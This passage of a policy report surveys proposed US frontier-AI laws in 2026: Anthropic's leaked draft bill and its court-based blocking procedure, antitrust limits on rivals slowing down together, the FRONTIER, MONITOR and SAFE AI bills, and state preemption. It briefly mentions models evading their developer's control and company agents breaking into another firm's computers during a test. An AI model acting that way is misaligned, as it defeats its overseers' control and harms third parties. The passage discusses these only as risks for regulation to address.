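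Critics concentrated on the thresholds in Anthropic's draft, which were 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, had already used the same numbers to define catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a company has to write about, which is reasonable, but Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could intervene. The danger also had to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

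The procedure for blocking a model mattered more than the numbers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would have decided every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing required the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

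Under the draft, evaluators could have certified themselves as qualified, and companies could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or defined what made a model safe. The draft would also have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

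It is reasonable to want a court involved. A president who can switch off a company's main product overnight could use this power to punish a critic, and Hashim concedes that a capricious executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. He also found that the draft improved on FRONTIER in its provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. But a law can let officials act at once and still protect companies from abuse by having a judge review the order soon afterwards.

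Anthropic quickly agreed to revise the draft's language on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted because newer ideas, such as pacing, were not yet ready for legal text. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is asking for what is in it. Congress could easily have taken the draft as the most that even the industry's safety advocates thought necessary.

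On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That makes it less likely that he was deliberately saying one thing in public and seeking another in private, but it is not very reassuring about the company. Government power to block dangerous models was one of Amodei's main public demands, and Anthropic sent Congress a text that put obstacles in the way of using that power without him having read it.

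### Could rivals agree to slow down?

Antitrust law would be another obstacle for companies that wanted to pace AI development without waiting for a regulator. Since 1890, American law has forbidden competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might view the agreement as a safety measure or as a way for three dominant companies to save money while customers paid for older products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support, presumably referring to antitrust law.

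Companies can already cooperate in some ways. The law generally protects them when they lobby together for a regulation, even one that would limit competition. They can also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. But a favourable answer would not stop a private plaintiff from suing, so companies might still want Congress to grant an explicit antitrust exemption.

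A bipartisan bill from July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, is narrower. It would let companies share more information about security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Its main target is foreign developers that copy American models. The bill might help two companies warn each other about an attack, but it probably wouldn't help them agree to postpone a product.

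A broad exemption would let the leading companies set their own pace and decide when they had slowed down enough. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring an official to approve each agreement and publish its terms. It could avoid the problem by having a regulator set a limit for everyone, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another to slow down.

### Three federal bills

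The first serious attempt at a federal law was bipartisan. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on that draft.

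FRONTIER kept the safety framework at its centre. Large developers would have to write a framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit, and the government would set minimum requirements for what the framework contains. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If the verifiers found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

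The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh findings. A company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. FRONTIER also protected companies from arbitrary orders, but it let officials stop a model before the company could challenge the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

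The July version also had a peculiar safety standard. Verifiers would ask whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, which is ten expected deaths. If the model is also likely to save a hundred lives through better medicine, it would seem to pass. The standard is close to the companies' own argument for building AI, and a company confident enough about the benefits could use it to justify a very large risk.

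By early December, three bills that took different approaches were under discussion. Trahan had revised FRONTIER without Obernolte, though she was still talking to him. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself." Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE AI the only one of the three with support from both parties.

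| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who can block a model | What the company decides | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The company, in its framework | Nobody | Thresholds, safeguards and release | In force |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody while it is voluntary | Whether to take part | Proposal |
| Amodei's five principles | A future law, with details still open | The government | How to build within the limits | Proposal |
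| Anthropic's draft bill | No public body | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Its evaluator and most safety decisions | Anthropic is revising it |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Unnamed | Unnamed | Everything, for now | Proposal |
| FRONTIER (revised) | The company, without a binding federal safety standard | The Commerce Department | The content of its framework | Not passed |
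| MONITOR | A Commerce Department regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval | How to earn approval | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI | The government | The Commerce Secretary | How to meet the standard | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would create a licensing system much like the one Altman asked for in 2023, requiring approval before each release. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would do the testing under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, whereas SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies. SAFE AI thus borrows Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators but makes them answer to the public. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had also called Amodei's idea one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law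 should require it of every company.

SAFE AI would do the most to take decisions away from the companies. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs companies use, and could require meaningful human oversight. It could in practice forbid fully automated AI research. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested a yearly limit on capability growth, and the bill would let officials impose such a limit on the company. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a company's agents broke into another firm's computers during a test, the victim would have a clearer claim to compensation.

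Two other proposals show how much the proposed restrictions now vary. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the July statement on pacing by employees of AI companies, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then. The act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, but would leave companies free to continue. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would apply to companies regardless of their expertise.

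### State laws and the next Congress

For most of 2026, the hardest question was whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. Companies dislike following different rules in different states. Developers already have to meet different reporting deadlines in California and New York, and other states could add their own deadlines, definitions and audits. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that such a patchwork is costly and self-defeating, and that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state rules.

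Safety advocates fear a weak federal law that blocks stronger state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override state laws. In September, a coalition that included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and to leave states free to exceed them. The letter is from ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

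Anthropic has opposed one federal override of state AI laws and proposed another. In 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Anthropic's October 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and its critics mention no time limit. Unlike the 2025 proposal, the draft offered federal safeguards in return, but they were very weak compared with what the states would have given up.

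The companies have been losing this argument since. None of the three federal bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and his co-authors call a remarkable shift. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California's legislators opened their new session with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight. One would station independent safety auditors inside frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). That bill would make compulsory what Anthropic and OpenAI now do voluntarily. Newsweek notes that the June federal draft could conflict with some of these bills if Congress revived it.

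No frontier AI bill is close to becoming federal law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills of various kinds had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January expires when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on them. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican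 representatives.

Even if SAFE AI passes quickly, it might take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the law would take effect 18 months after it was signed, so a bill signed in March 2027 would not fully apply until September 2028. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027. If that happens, the work of setting standards and limiting the pace of AI development would begin only afterward.
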